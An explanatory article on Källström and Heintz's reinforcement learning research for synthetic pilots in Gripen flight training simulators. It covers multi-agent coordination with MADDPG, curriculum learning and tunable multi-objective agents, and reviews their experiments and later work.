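# Johan Källström and Fredrik Heintz's multi-agent reinforcement learning for air combat simulation

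## What were Källström and Heintz trying to build, and why train it instead of scripting it?

In 2019 and 2020 Johan Källström, a doctoral student at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and at Linköping University, and Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at the same university, trained teams of simulated aircraft. They wanted fighter pilots to be able to practise with and against such aircraft in simulators. They used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Their central paper is *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The learning aircraft cooperated with one another, and their opponents, where a scenario had any, were scripted attackers or fixed air defences.

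### Why fighter pilots train in simulators

Flying a fighter is expensive, and airspace and safety rules restrict what pilots may rehearse in one. An air force seldom owns aircraft that perform like a likely enemy's. Live training may also reveal tactics to anyone watching, as Källström and Heintz noted in their slides for a Stockholm aerospace congress in October 2019.

Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective Pilot Training*, describe the usual remedy, which mixes three kinds of simulation. In live simulation, real people operate real systems. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, such as a flight simulator. In constructive simulation, both the people and the systems are simulated. A network can join all three, so that a pilot in the air and a colleague in a simulator on the ground can fly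 together and meet aircraft that nobody is flying. Aircraft, vehicles and units that no person controls are called computer-generated forces.

Virtual simulation removes the limits on air space, but every extra participant needs a simulator and a person to sit in it. Simulators on the ground also represent close combat poorly, because g-forces affect how well a pilot performs there. Constructive simulation needs little more than computers, and can even run on board a real aircraft to show its pilot simulated opponents. Källström and Heintz cite a 2009 estimate from the Dutch national aerospace laboratory that such embedded simulation could make live training 30% more effective at the same cost. But the behaviour of the simulated pilots limits how good the training can be.

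For now, people make up for the shortcomings of that behaviour. The instructor decides what the trainees should learn. Role-players fly the other aircraft, friendly or hostile, and get no training themselves. Operators sometimes take manual control of the computer-generated forces to steer the scenario as the instructor needs. When money is short, one person may do all of these jobs, and the workload can prevent them from running the intended scenario.

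Källström and Heintz wanted to build a synthetic pilot, a computer program that flies a simulated aircraft in a training scenario well enough to replace a role-player, with little help from an operator. They also sketched a more ambitious idea, a synthetic trainer that would work out what each trainee needed to practise and act accordingly. Their experiments dealt only with how the synthetic pilot decides what to do.

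### What is wrong with a script

Engineers normally write a synthetic pilot's behaviour model by hand, setting out the rules that decide what it does. One common form is the behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions. In one of Källström and Heintz's experiments, the scripted attackers follow a very short tree that has them attack if nothing threatens them and go home otherwise.

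Scripting richer behaviour takes time. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, attribute much of the delay to the split in knowledge between instructors and software engineers. Instructors know how an opponent should fly but usually cannot program it, so they depend on engineers who do not know the tactics, may be busy elsewhere, and may need several attempts to get it right. Meanwhile, the aircraft gets new systems and the likely opponents change, so the training material becomes outdated.

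Strand, Gorton and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment give a similar account in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023). They say handcrafted models are slow to produce and still predictable. Pilots exploit the models' weak spots instead of practising what the session is for, and instructors, who are already scarce, end up micromanaging the simulated aircraft. This account is only partly independent, because they cite a later study by Källström for the point about micromanagement, though they cite Armon Toubman of Leiden University for predictability.

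Källström and Heintz propose instead that the instructor state what a synthetic pilot should achieve and let a learning algorithm find out how. Recordings of people flying real or simulated air battles are hard to come by, so the algorithm can't easily learn by copying human pilots. Reinforcement learning needs no recordings because the program generates its own experience by flying in the simulator.

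Others had tried machine learning on computer-generated forces, using evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and dynamic scripting, a technique from computer games. According to Källström and Heintz, none of this work was mature enough for commercial simulation software, and much of it dealt with one-on-one combat, often with a single learning agent. They concentrated on teams because real pilots fly in groups of at least two.

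### The project, the people and the simulator

The work was part of a project that Saab's aeronautics division coordinated from November 2017 to December 2021. Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency, contributed SEK 5 million. On Vinnova's page *LVC Simulation for Improved Training Efficiency*, the project members describe the outcome as a base of knowledge at a low level of technology readiness, still some way from a product. They did less evaluation with pilots in the loop than planned because the difficulties of air combat drew them towards developing algorithms. WASP, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, also supported the work. It is Sweden's largest individual research programme and is funded by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation.

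Before starting a doctorate, Källström worked on modelling and simulation for Saab's flight training systems. He defended his thesis on 8 December 2023, with Heintz as main supervisor, according to WASP's *PhD Defense* (2023). In 2019, Heintz was an associate professor, ran WASP's graduate school and sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. He is now a full professor and co-director of WASP, and Linköping University's *Fredrik Heintz* also lists him as a member of the EU's scientific panel on AI and a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

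Saab's part in the project gave the researchers access to simulation software of a kind that academic groups rarely have. It is part of the Saab Gripen Flight Training Simulators, on which pilots of the company's Gripen fighter train. Much earlier research on the same learning methods used gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares. The Gripen software is far more detailed and therefore much slower to run, which is a problem when an agent needs tens of thousands of practice flights. Although the simulator was realistic, the scenarios in these experiments were simple.

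### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop that repeats at each time step. The agent, here a synthetic pilot, receives a description of the situation, such as its own heading and the positions of the other aircraft. This description is called the state, or an observation if sensors and data links provide only part of the situation. The agent then chooses an action, such as a left turn at 3 g. The simulator computes what happens next, and the agent receives the new state and a single number, the reward. One run of the scenario, from its start to its end or time limit, is called an episode.

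In textbook terms, all this is a Markov decision process with five parts: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the transition dynamics T (how one state leads to the next), the reward function R and a discount factor γ. In Källström and Heintz's set-up, a layer of software between the simulator and the learning algorithm turns simulator data into observations, calculates the reward and converts the agent's choice into a command for the aircraft. A researcher can set a different task by changing this layer, without modifying the simulator.

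The designer writes only a reward function, such as −1 for every second that passes and +100 for reaching a target, and doesn't tell the agent which actions are right. The agent tries to find a policy, a function π from its observations to its actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In this work the policy is usually a small neural network.

"Over time" needs a precise meaning, and the discount factor supplies it. It is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return, the average total of discounted rewards that the agent would collect by starting in s and following π from then on:

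V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all chance outcomes. Källström and Heintz use γ = 0.95 in several experiments, with time steps of one second. At that setting the agent is rather short-sighted, because a reward of 100 a minute ahead counts for only about 4.6 now, compared with the full 100 at γ = 1.

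V is a value function. A related function, Q_π(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. Q_π is more useful for choosing an action because it gives a value for each one.

The agent does not know Q at first and must estimate it from experience. Suppose its current estimate for a certain turn in a certain state is 10. It makes the turn, receives a reward of −1 and lands in a state where its best option has an estimated value of 14. With γ = 0.95, this gives a new estimate of −1 + 0.95 × 14 = 12.3, so the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way from 10 towards 12.3. After enough repetitions, a distant reward affects the estimates for the early decisions that led to it. The agent must also try actions that look worse, or it would never discover that some of them are better.

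Some algorithms learn only a value function and then pick the action with the highest value. This is hard when actions are continuous, as with a turn at any load between 2 and 4 g, because there are infinitely many to compare. Actor-critic methods therefore train two functions. The actor is the policy and chooses the action. The critic is a value function and estimates how good that action was. If the critic estimates that a slightly harder turn would have been worth more, the algorithm adjusts the actor to turn slightly harder in similar situations. After training, only the actor is needed. MADDPG, the algorithm used in most of the team experiments, gives each agent's critic the observations and actions of every agent during training.

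### Three uses and the rewards they call for

The synthetic pilot's behavior then depends on the reward function, and the right reward function depends on how the instructor wants to use the pilot. Källström and Heintz identified three uses in the 2020 paper, based on interviews with experienced pilots.

One aim is to make training content easier to produce. An instructor would describe an opponent's goals or behaviour in familiar language, or an expert pilot would fly the task once as a demonstration. The agent should then behave like a particular kind of opponent and follow its doctrine, the established procedures of the force it represents. This calls for a dense reward, one that gives frequent feedback and incorporates a good deal of knowledge about the opponent.

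Another use is to create more advanced opponents that can challenge experienced pilots and perhaps expose flaws in tactics that people have devised. A detailed reward is poorly suited to this, because it steers the agent towards what its designer already believes to be good flying. Källström and Heintz prefer a sparse reward here, which gives useful feedback only rarely, for instance when the agent wins. The drawback is that an agent may act for a very long time before it earns anything to learn from. Their earlier paper on open-source software illustrates this problem using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player earns nothing until it has collected a key, and where standard agents struggled to get out of the first room. Curriculum learning, which starts with easy versions of a task, is one way to address this.

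Instructors also want synthetic pilots that differ from one another and suit the current trainee, so the agent must be able to pursue different objectives after training. The reward is therefore a list of numbers, one for each objective, and the agent takes the priorities among the objectives as an input that an instructor can change.

These uses conflict. An agent rewarded for following doctrine is unlikely to invent new tactics, but without that constraint it may fly in ways no real air force does.

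### What pilots said they wanted

Källström and colleagues asked pilots about this more systematically in *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems using Machine Learning Agents* (2022). They interviewed three pilots repeatedly and then surveyed 25. The participants were experienced fighter pilots from the Swedish Air Force and test pilots from Saab. The survey had nine statements, each about the importance of some feature of synthetic pilots, and respondents scored each from 1 to 10 for three phases of training. In basic training, a pilot learns to handle a new aircraft or a new version of one. Tactical procedure training covers sensors, data links and weapons in typical combat situations. In mission training, teams carry out whole operations.

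The researchers warn that the sample is small and may not represent pilots in general. It also over-represents people close to the product. Statements that begin "It is important that" are easy to agree with, so the differences between phases are more informative than the high scores.

For basic training, the pilots wanted simple, predictable entities, because unexpected behaviour distracts someone learning to use a new sensor. Aircraft that fly fixed routes, or even stay frozen in place, are enough. The pilots gave challenging opponents a low median score for this phase and high ones for the other two. They rated advanced behaviour as modestly important in basic training and very important in mission training, where they also agreed with each other most. Doctrinal behaviour and an element of surprise also mattered more in the later phases. Without surprise, trainees learn how the scenario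 plays out.

They also wanted the synthetic pilots to be fallible. Human role-players make small deliberate mistakes for trainees to spot and punish, and an opponent that evades every missile gives trainees no chance to practise this. Fallibility is an awkward goal for reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for getting better. Synthetic wingmates scored well for the later phases, though the pilots said in interviews that they would still need to train with the people they would fly beside in combat, even if a synthetic wingmate had human-level intelligence. Opinion on voice communication was split, with scores around the middle of the range.

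In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training* (2023), Källström writes that one of the study's most important findings was the need for synthetic pilots to adapt their behaviour to the phase of training and the individual trainee. Saab has since announced a training product with a similar aim, Project Skynapse. According to AIN (2026), it will use AI to fit Gripen E simulator missions to each pilot's weaknesses, and a small group of users already has it. The AIN report does not connect Skynapse with Källström's research.

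All three phases required that an instructor be able to explain in the debriefing why a synthetic pilot did what it did, such as why it fired a missile at that moment. Scripts make this easier because an engineer can trace the rule behind an action, and they also provide the predictability that pilots want early on. A neural network has no such rule to trace. The case for training synthetic pilots is therefore strongest in the tactical and mission phases, where scripts are too predictable and too slow to update, though even there a trained synthetic pilot's actions are somewhat harder to explain in the debriefing.

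## Can several simulated aircraft learn to divide a task among themselves?

Källström and Heintz wanted simulated aircraft in a team to learn to divide the work among themselves, without a script that assigns each one a job. The researchers largely succeeded in simple scenarios, but the result depended heavily on how much else the aircraft had to learn at the same time.

### Why learning together is hard

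Two defenders, A and B, might face one attacker to the north and another to the south. Early in training, B tends to fly south, so A earns a good reward by flying north and raises its estimate of that choice's value. When B starts flying north too, the same choice in the same situation earns A less because nobody is covering the south. A's estimate is now wrong, even though A and the simulator both work as before.

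Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, call such an environment non-stationary because, from any one agent's point of view, it changes as the others learn. This also undermines experience replay, in which the algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. A stored step in which A flew north reflects what B was doing at the time, and B may since have changed its policy. DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends, depends on experience replay.

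A team's reward is also a noisy signal for each member. One aircraft may make a good turn just as another makes a bad one, and the reward falls for both. Working out who contributed what is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as the team grows. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which N agents each choose between two actions and earn a reward only when all their choices match. If the agents start by choosing at random, the chance that a single sample pushes their policies in the right direction is proportional to 0.5^N, so it halves with every agent added.

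### How MADDPG works

MADDPG takes advantage of the fact that training happens in a simulator, where the algorithm can read the data of every aircraft. Each agent i gets its own critic:

Q_i(o₁, …, o_N, a₁, …, a_N)

The critic takes the observations o and actions a of all N agents and estimates agent i's expected return. The policy, π_i(o_i), takes only the agent's own observation. After training, each aircraft uses only its policy. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

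In the example above, A's critic receives "A north, B south" and "A north, B north" as different inputs, so it can learn a different value for each. The next state depends only on the current state and every aircraft's action, whatever policies produced those actions, so old steps in the buffer remain accurate records of what a given set of actions leads to. The long-run value still changes during training because it depends on how the teammates will act later, so MADDPG reduces the problem but does not remove it.

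Each training update has two parts. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and computes a target for the critic:

y = r_i + γ Q̄_i(o₁′, …, o_N′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

Here r_i is the reward agent i received, o′ are the observations one step later, and a′ are the actions that slowly updated copies of the policies would choose given o′. Q̄_i is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target y from changing abruptly. The algorithm moves Q_i towards y, then adjusts π_i to raise Q_i while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

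Lowe and colleagues tested the method in a simple two-dimensional world. In one task, a "speaker" could see which of three coloured landmarks was correct, and a "listener" had to go to it. With DDPG and several other single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks instead. With MADDPG, the listener reached the correct landmark 84.0% of the time.

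The gain was smaller in a task where agents had to spread out and cover a set of landmarks. With two agents, MADDPG nearly halved the number of collisions but only slightly reduced the distance to the landmarks. This task most resembles the ones that Källström and Heintz gave their aircraft, so the largest gains in the original MADDPG paper are a poor guide to how much the method helped the aircraft. Källström and Heintz compared MADDPG with DDPG only in their 2020 airstrike experiment.

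The critic's input grows with every agent added, which is manageable for two or three aircraft but awkward for large formations.

### Three defenders against three attackers

In the first team experiment, in 2019, three learning aircraft protected three high-value assets from three scripted attackers. When a defender came within 5 km of an attacker, the attacker flew home and then tried again. Källström and Heintz gave all three defenders the same reward at each time step:

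r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

Here d₁ is the distance from the first attacker to its nearest defender, and likewise for the other two. If the distances are 4, 10 and 30 km, the reward is −44, measured in kilometres. Placing a second defender next to the same attacker doesn't increase the reward, so the team does best when each defender covers a different attacker. The formula doesn't include the assets, so it measures how closely the team shadows the attackers and only indirectly how well it protects the assets.

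Each defender observed the relative positions of all the other aircraft over the last four time steps. Källström and Heintz then compared different kinds of action:

- **Steering.** Every second, the agent flew straight on or turned left or right at 2 to 4 g. An episode lasted 600 steps, or ten minutes.
- **Steering with messages.** The agent also broadcast three numbers to its teammates at each step. The numbers had no set meaning, so the team had to develop its own code.
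- **Choosing a target.** Every ten seconds, the agent picked an attacker, and a lower-level controller flew the aircraft towards it.

As a baseline, Källström and Heintz used defenders that were each hard-coded to pursue a different attacker. This rule is strong because it guarantees that the team splits up, but it doesn't account for where the aircraft start, so it sometimes sends them on needlessly long flights.

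The agents that chose targets quickly came close to the baseline in a training run of 30,000 episodes. Silent agents that steered improved fast at first and then levelled off, and over 90,000 episodes their later progress was slow and varied from run to run. Källström and Heintz explain that these agents had to learn to fly towards the protected area before they could discover that splitting up helped. Agents that choose targets don't have to learn to fly there, because the controller already steers them to the target.

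That makes the comparison more informative about design than about cooperation. The target-choosing agents had an easier problem, because they chose among three options every ten seconds instead of making a continuous choice every second. They also came close to the performance of a simple script but did not clearly beat it.

Agents that exchanged messages learned faster than those that didn't and ended with slightly more reward. Källström and Heintz tested messages only with agents that controlled steering, so we don't know whether messages would help agents that already choose targets.

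In a variant, three aircraft had to spread out over three ground targets. The steering agents soon settled on a poor policy unless they started close to the targets. Agents that chose targets did better. Some matched the hard-coded baseline, but others struggled, possibly because the targets sometimes lay close together.

Källström and Heintz concluded that low-level steering may be a bad way to learn high-level tactics and suggested splitting the problem between higher and lower levels of control.

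### Two aircraft, three points and a rare reward

The defence reward changed with every metre flown, so the agents always had some indication of whether they were doing better. In the reconnaissance experiment of 2020, Källström and Heintz took most of that guidance away. Two aircraft started at random places on the edge of a circle with a radius of 20 km and had to visit three points inside it as quickly as possible. They again controlled their aircraft by steering. At each one-second step, an agent received:

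r = 50 × (points it visited in that step) − 1

An aircraft visited a point by coming within 1 km of it. The agent that made the visit received the reward of 50, but both agents lost 1 per second until the team had visited all three points or 300 seconds had passed. Each agent therefore also benefited from its teammate's visits, which could end the penalty sooner.

The reward is sparse. The zone around a point covers only 1/400 of the circle, so an aircraft that turns at random will seldom enter it. The agents received the positions of all three points, so they did not have to search for them. They had to learn that flying to a point was worthwhile, and then which aircraft should go to which point.

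Källström and Heintz dealt with the sparse reward through curriculum learning, and made the early lessons easier by shrinking the circle. In a circle with a radius of 5 km, the zone around each point covers 1/25 of the area, and even a clumsy aircraft will sometimes enter one. All three of their curricula used this small circle for the first 10,000 episodes and then drew the radius at random from larger ranges:

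- **Curriculum 1** moved fastest. It reached its last stage, with radii of 10 to 20 km, after 30,000 episodes.
- **Curriculum 2** used the same ranges but stayed longer on medium-sized circles, and reached the last stage after 45,000 episodes.
- **Curriculum 3** kept small circles in the mix throughout. Its last stage, with radii of 5 to 20 km, began after 40,000 episodes.

The researchers trained every agent for 50,000 episodes, repeated each training run with five random seeds, and then tested the agents in 1,000 simulations. For comparison, they trained other agents on circles of one fixed size. The scores below are means and standard deviations.

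| Training | Test at 5 km | Test at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km only | 58.3 ± 15.7 | −454.1 ± 165.4 |
| 10 km only | not tested | −403.7 ± 167.6 |
| 20 km only | not tested | −587.0 ± 26.4 |
| Curriculum 1 | 80.8 ± 56.7 | −146.1 ± 136.1 |
| Curriculum 2 | 60.8 ± 105.0 | −184.5 ± 156.1 |
| Curriculum 3 | 81.4 ± 51.0 | −177.0 ± 156.2 |

If the score adds up the rewards of both aircraft, as the paper's description of its training curves suggests, a team that visits nothing scores 2 × 300 × (−1) = −600. The agents that trained only on the full-sized task had learned almost nothing after 50,000 episodes. They scored −587.0, only 13 points higher, which at 50 points a visit is about one visit every four episodes.

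Under the same interpretation, a team that visited all three points in 148 seconds would score about −146, the average for Curriculum 1. But the average may instead come from many quick successes and a few failures, since a team that runs out of time with two points visited gets −500. That mixture would also produce a wide spread like the one in the table.

Training with a curriculum clearly helped. Even Curriculum 2, which gave its agents only 5,000 episodes with the largest circles, scored about 400 points higher than training on the full task for 50,000 episodes. It is far less certain which curriculum is best. Curriculum 1 leads the others by 31 and 38 points, but the standard deviations range from 136 to 156 and each result comes from five training runs. Curriculum 1 also gave its agents the most practice on large circles, which might explain its lead even if the order of the lessons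 made no difference.

Källström and Heintz also note that agents trained at 10 km beat those trained at 5 km on the full task. They suggest that coordination matters less in a small circle, so agents trained there never learned it. That is plausible, but the 50-point gap is again small compared with the spread.

Unlike the defence experiment, this one had no scripted baseline. The agents received the positions of the points, so an engineer could write a simple rule that sends each aircraft to the nearest unvisited point, and that rule might well score higher than −146.1. The experiment shows that a curriculum can make learning work despite a sparse reward, but not whether learning was a better way to get this behaviour than writing a rule.

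### A person joins the team

All these agents had practised only with one another. A synthetic wingmate has to work with a human, who may behave quite differently from the partners it trained with. Källström and colleagues tested this on a small scale in the 2022 study for which they surveyed pilots.

They reused the 2019 defence task and trained three agents for 90,000 episodes to steer their aircraft without communicating. For the test, they made the layout more compact, so that it was harder to see which defender should take which attacker, and replaced one agent with a person. The participants were three experienced simulator engineers, two of whom had extensive experience as pilots, but none had been a fighter pilot. Each flew five runs with a joystick, an outside view on one monitor and a map on another. A run lasted two minutes and counted as a success if the team intercepted all three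 attackers.

Mixed teams of people and agents succeeded in 80% of runs, as did teams of agents alone, but the mixed teams earned slightly more reward. Both kinds of team tried to send one aircraft to each attacker, and both had trouble when two aircraft went for the same one. People resolved these conflicts faster. The engineers' main complaint was that an agent might keep going after an attacker that a human teammate was already pursuing. Two agents pursuing the same attacker also had difficulty settling which of them was better placed to continue.

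The agents also turned frequently, while the people more often flew straight. Nothing in the reward discouraged needless turning. This is a defect for pilot training, because an opponent or wingmate that weaves about for no reason doesn't look like a human pilot. The researchers suggested penalising aggressive manoeuvres or letting the agents choose targets instead of turns. An agent could then also send its choice of target to its teammates over the data link, which the engineers thought would make coordination easier.

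Three people flew five mixed runs each, so 80% means 12 successes in 15 runs. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%, a range too wide to show that mixed teams are as good as all-agent teams, or better. The trial does show that agents trained only with one another can share a simple task with a person in a changed layout. It also exposed faults that were not visible in the reward curves. It provides no evidence about training value, because none of the participants was there to learn.

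### What later systems do differently

Research on the subject has grown quickly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) counted 13 publications from 2020 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, and 48 from 2023. Most of the newer work deals with fights between aircraft, so its win rates cannot be compared with Källström and Heintz's scores, although the methods can be.

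MADDPG is no longer popular. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer methods such as Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization (MAPPO) often perform better, though many of them still use a centralised critic. MAPPO limits how far a single update can change a policy, which makes training steadier. Pierron and Lahire describe it as one of the most reliable and widely used baselines.

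The split between levels of control that Källström and Heintz recommended in 2019 has become common. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) first trained networks to fight or escape in a two-dimensional simulator. They then trained a "commander" network to select between fighting and escaping for each aircraft. They trained the fighting network on a five-level curriculum, from stationary opponents to earlier versions of itself, a form of self-play. Training without the curriculum gave worse results.

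Their best commander won 63.7% of three-against-three fights, lost 16.2% and drew the rest. The opposing aircraft switched between fighting and fleeing at random, so the win rate mostly reflects the advantage of choosing well over choosing at random. A commander that could only order an attack or an escape won 53.5%, less than one that could also choose which opponent to attack. This supports the 2019 finding that learning is useful at the level of choosing targets.

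They also found that the team did worse in tests when each aircraft's reward included half of what its teammates earned than when each was rewarded for its own fighting. Sharing helped the more agile type of aircraft and hurt the other type, which the researchers attribute to the credit assignment problem. Källström and Heintz's defenders shared their reward completely.

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a related team (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) moved to three dimensions and realistic flight physics. They trained their aircraft in single combat and their commander in three-against-three fights. Their curriculum ended in league play, where each opponent is drawn at random from a pool of previously trained policies so that an agent can't succeed by exploiting the weaknesses of just one. The system won 90% of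 three-against-three fights and 83% of ten-against-ten fights, although it had never trained with teams that large. With MAPPO in place of the team's own learning algorithm, it won 88% and 80%, so the choice between the two made little difference.

A single network without the hierarchy won none of its fights. It had also trained without the curriculum and league play, so the experiment can't show how much each of the three contributed. As in the two-dimensional study, the opponents chose their tactics at random.

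Källström and Heintz set their curriculum schedules by hand and named automatic curricula as a goal for future work. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) combined MAPPO with an evolutionary search and a curriculum whose difficulty adapts during training. Their method learned faster than plain MAPPO and won more often in long-range fights between teams.

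Researchers have moved on from the older algorithms but kept some of the simplifications. Pierron and Lahire found that many studies still assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within a team, simplify radar or leave it out, and match equal numbers of identical aircraft against each other. Källström and Heintz's agents likewise received their teammates' positions at every step, with no radar or data link that could fail.

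## Can a trained agent be made more cautious or more daring without retraining?

A trained synthetic pilot normally has one fixed way of flying. An instructor who wants a bolder opponent for the next trainee needs a new reward function and another training run of tens of thousands of simulated flights. Källström and Heintz tried to avoid this by training an agent whose attitude to risk an instructor can change by adjusting one or a few numbers. In their experiments, these adjustments generally changed the agent's behaviour in the intended direction, but the "safety" being adjusted was only a rough proxy for survival.

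### From one reward to several

An ordinary reward has the designer's priorities built in. If an aircraft loses 1 point for every second of flight and another 5 for every second within range of a missile battery, the designer has decided that a second of exposure is as bad as five seconds of delay, and the agent learns only that trade-off.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives apart by giving each its own reward in a list, or vector. A learning algorithm still needs a single number to maximise, so a scalarisation function combines them, usually as a weighted sum:

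r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the reward for the first objective and w₁ is its weight, and so on. Suppose an aircraft gets −1 for time and −4 for exposure during one second of flight. With weights of 0.8 for time and 0.2 for exposure, the combined reward is −1.6. Swapping the weights makes it −3.4, about twice the penalty for the same second.

Källström and Heintz see another advantage here besides suiting the agent to the trainee. Instructors may find it hard to express what they want as a formula, but easy to choose after watching several agents fly. Källström and Heintz later co-wrote *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* with Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021).

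The simplest solution is to train a separate agent for each set of weights. But each agent requires a full training run, and the instructor can't choose weights between those sets.

### The tunable agent

Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training one network for a whole range of priorities. The procedure adds three steps to ordinary training:

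1. Before each episode, the program draws a set of weights at random from a chosen range.
2. The network receives these weights as extra inputs, next to its observation of the situation.
3. The program uses the same weights to calculate the agent's reward.

The network receives the priority weights as input, so it can learn to act differently in the same situation when the priorities change. After training, a person sets the weights by hand. The learning algorithm needs no changes because the observation is only slightly longer and the reward is an ordinary one. Källström and Heintz used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

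Abels, Roijers and colleagues had already fed priority weights to a network in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where they studied agents whose priorities change while they are still learning. Källström and Heintz instead wanted to prepare an agent in advance for a broad range of priorities.

Källström and Heintz tested this in an eight-by-eight gridworld. The agent had to collect two items in the upper corners, and scripted cars drove up and down a road between them. Crossing the road was shorter, but it broke traffic rules and the agent might hit a car. The weights covered each step taken, each item collected, each step on the road and each collision.

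When the weights heavily penalized road steps and collisions, the trained agent took the longer route, averaging 28.6 steps with practically no collisions. When the weights penalized delay, the same network crossed the road, finishing in 14.2 steps and hitting 2.14 cars per episode. Each route scored better under the weights that led the agent to choose it. With the delay penalty, the shortcut averaged about −124 and the detour −186, while with the heavy road and collision penalties, the shortcut averaged about −143 and the detour +71.

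Källström and Heintz also trained agents with fixed weights for comparison, and most behaved much like the tunable one. The exception was the fixed agent with the hasty weights, which often took the long way round and averaged 28.7 steps. The tunable agent avoided this habit, perhaps because training under other priorities had led it to explore more of the grid.

O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) reproduced the idea in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They rebuilt the agent from its published description and worked out some unreported settings by experiment. In a game where two learning predators hunt a prey, alone or together, they could shift a trained predator between cooperative and competitive behaviour.

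### A route past an air defence system

Later in 2019 Källström and Heintz moved the tunable agent to the Gripen simulator, where it controlled a single aircraft. The aircraft had to reach a target, and an air defence system with a 20 km range stood between the two. The aircraft always started from the same place, heading for the target. Every second, for at most 400 seconds, the agent chose to fly straight or to turn left or right at 2, 3 or 4 g.

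The reward had three parts. The aircraft earned the distance by which it had closed on the target since the last step, and lost 0.5 for every second. Within range of the air defence system it also received

r_ad = −((20 − d) / 10)²

where d is its distance from the system in kilometres. This penalty is zero at the edge of the range, −1 at 10 km and −4 at the centre.

The paper multiplies the three parts of the reward by the weights 1, θ and θ − 1. The priority weight θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much time matters relative to safety. The third weight is almost certainly a misprint for 1 − θ. At θ = 0.75, θ − 1 equals −0.25, which turns the penalty of −4 for a second over the centre of the air defence system into a reward of +1. The time penalty for that second is only 0.375, so the aircraft would gain reward by circling there. But the trained aircraft flew around the centre,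 and Källström and Heintz list "negative rewards for time and proximity to air defense system" in their slides. With a weight of 1 − θ, the proximity penalty for a second over the centre is 1 at θ = 0.75 and only 0.2 at θ = 0.95.

Källström and Heintz trained fixed agents for θ = 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, each for 10 million time steps. They trained the tunable agent for 30 million, drawing θ between 0.75 and 1 before each episode, and repeated all the training with five random seeds. At 0.95 and 0.85, the tunable agents earned about as much reward as the fixed ones. At 0.75, the most cautious setting, they did worse because one of the five failed to reach the target. In the example routes, the tunable agent passed closer to the centre of the threat than the fixed agents.

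So the tunable agent used as much training as the three fixed ones together. It saves training only if the instructor wants more than three settings, though it can also be set to any value in between. The failed agent shows that a network can work at one setting and break down at another, so someone would need to test the whole range before an instructor used it. The agent failed at the edge of the range, perhaps partly because it had practised with neighbouring values on only one side.

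### Two aircraft and a jammer

In the 2020 airstrike experiment, Källström and Heintz combined adjustable priorities with teamwork. A strike aircraft had to come within 10 km of a target protected by an air defence system. An escort carried a jamming pod, which makes it harder for the system's radar to locate the two aircraft. The jammer works best when the escort, the strike aircraft and the target are in a straight line, so the pair could either take time to line up or fly directly to the target. The target and both aircraft started in random positions, and the researchers considered only horizontal geometry.

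Each second, each aircraft chose a speed between Mach 0.4 and 1.2 and one of two directions. It could head for the target or move into formation, which for the strike aircraft meant flying towards the escort. The agents therefore chose between goals and did not have to learn how to steer. Both received this reward:

r = θ · r_time + (1 − θ) · r_safe + r_tgt

The time reward r_time is −1 per second. The safety reward r_safe has two components. The formation component is −0.2 times the distance between the escort and its proper place, 5 km behind the strike aircraft on the line to the target. The alignment component reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the jammer points exactly at both the strike aircraft and the target. It shrinks as the angles to them grow, and is zero if either lies outside the jammer's 60-degree field of view.

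These numbers determine how much delay is worth accepting to reduce formation error. The penalty is θ for each second of flight and 0.2(1 − θ) for each second that one unit of formation error lasts. At θ = 0.2 these penalties are 0.2 and 0.16, so one unit of error for one second is as bad as 0.8 seconds of delay. At θ = 0.8 they are 0.8 and 0.04, so the same error is only as bad as 0.05 seconds of delay. The cautious team, with θ = 0.2, should therefore accept sixteen times as much delay to correct the same error. The paper doesn't give the unit of formation error, but only kilometres would make the components similar in size, as the researchers intended.

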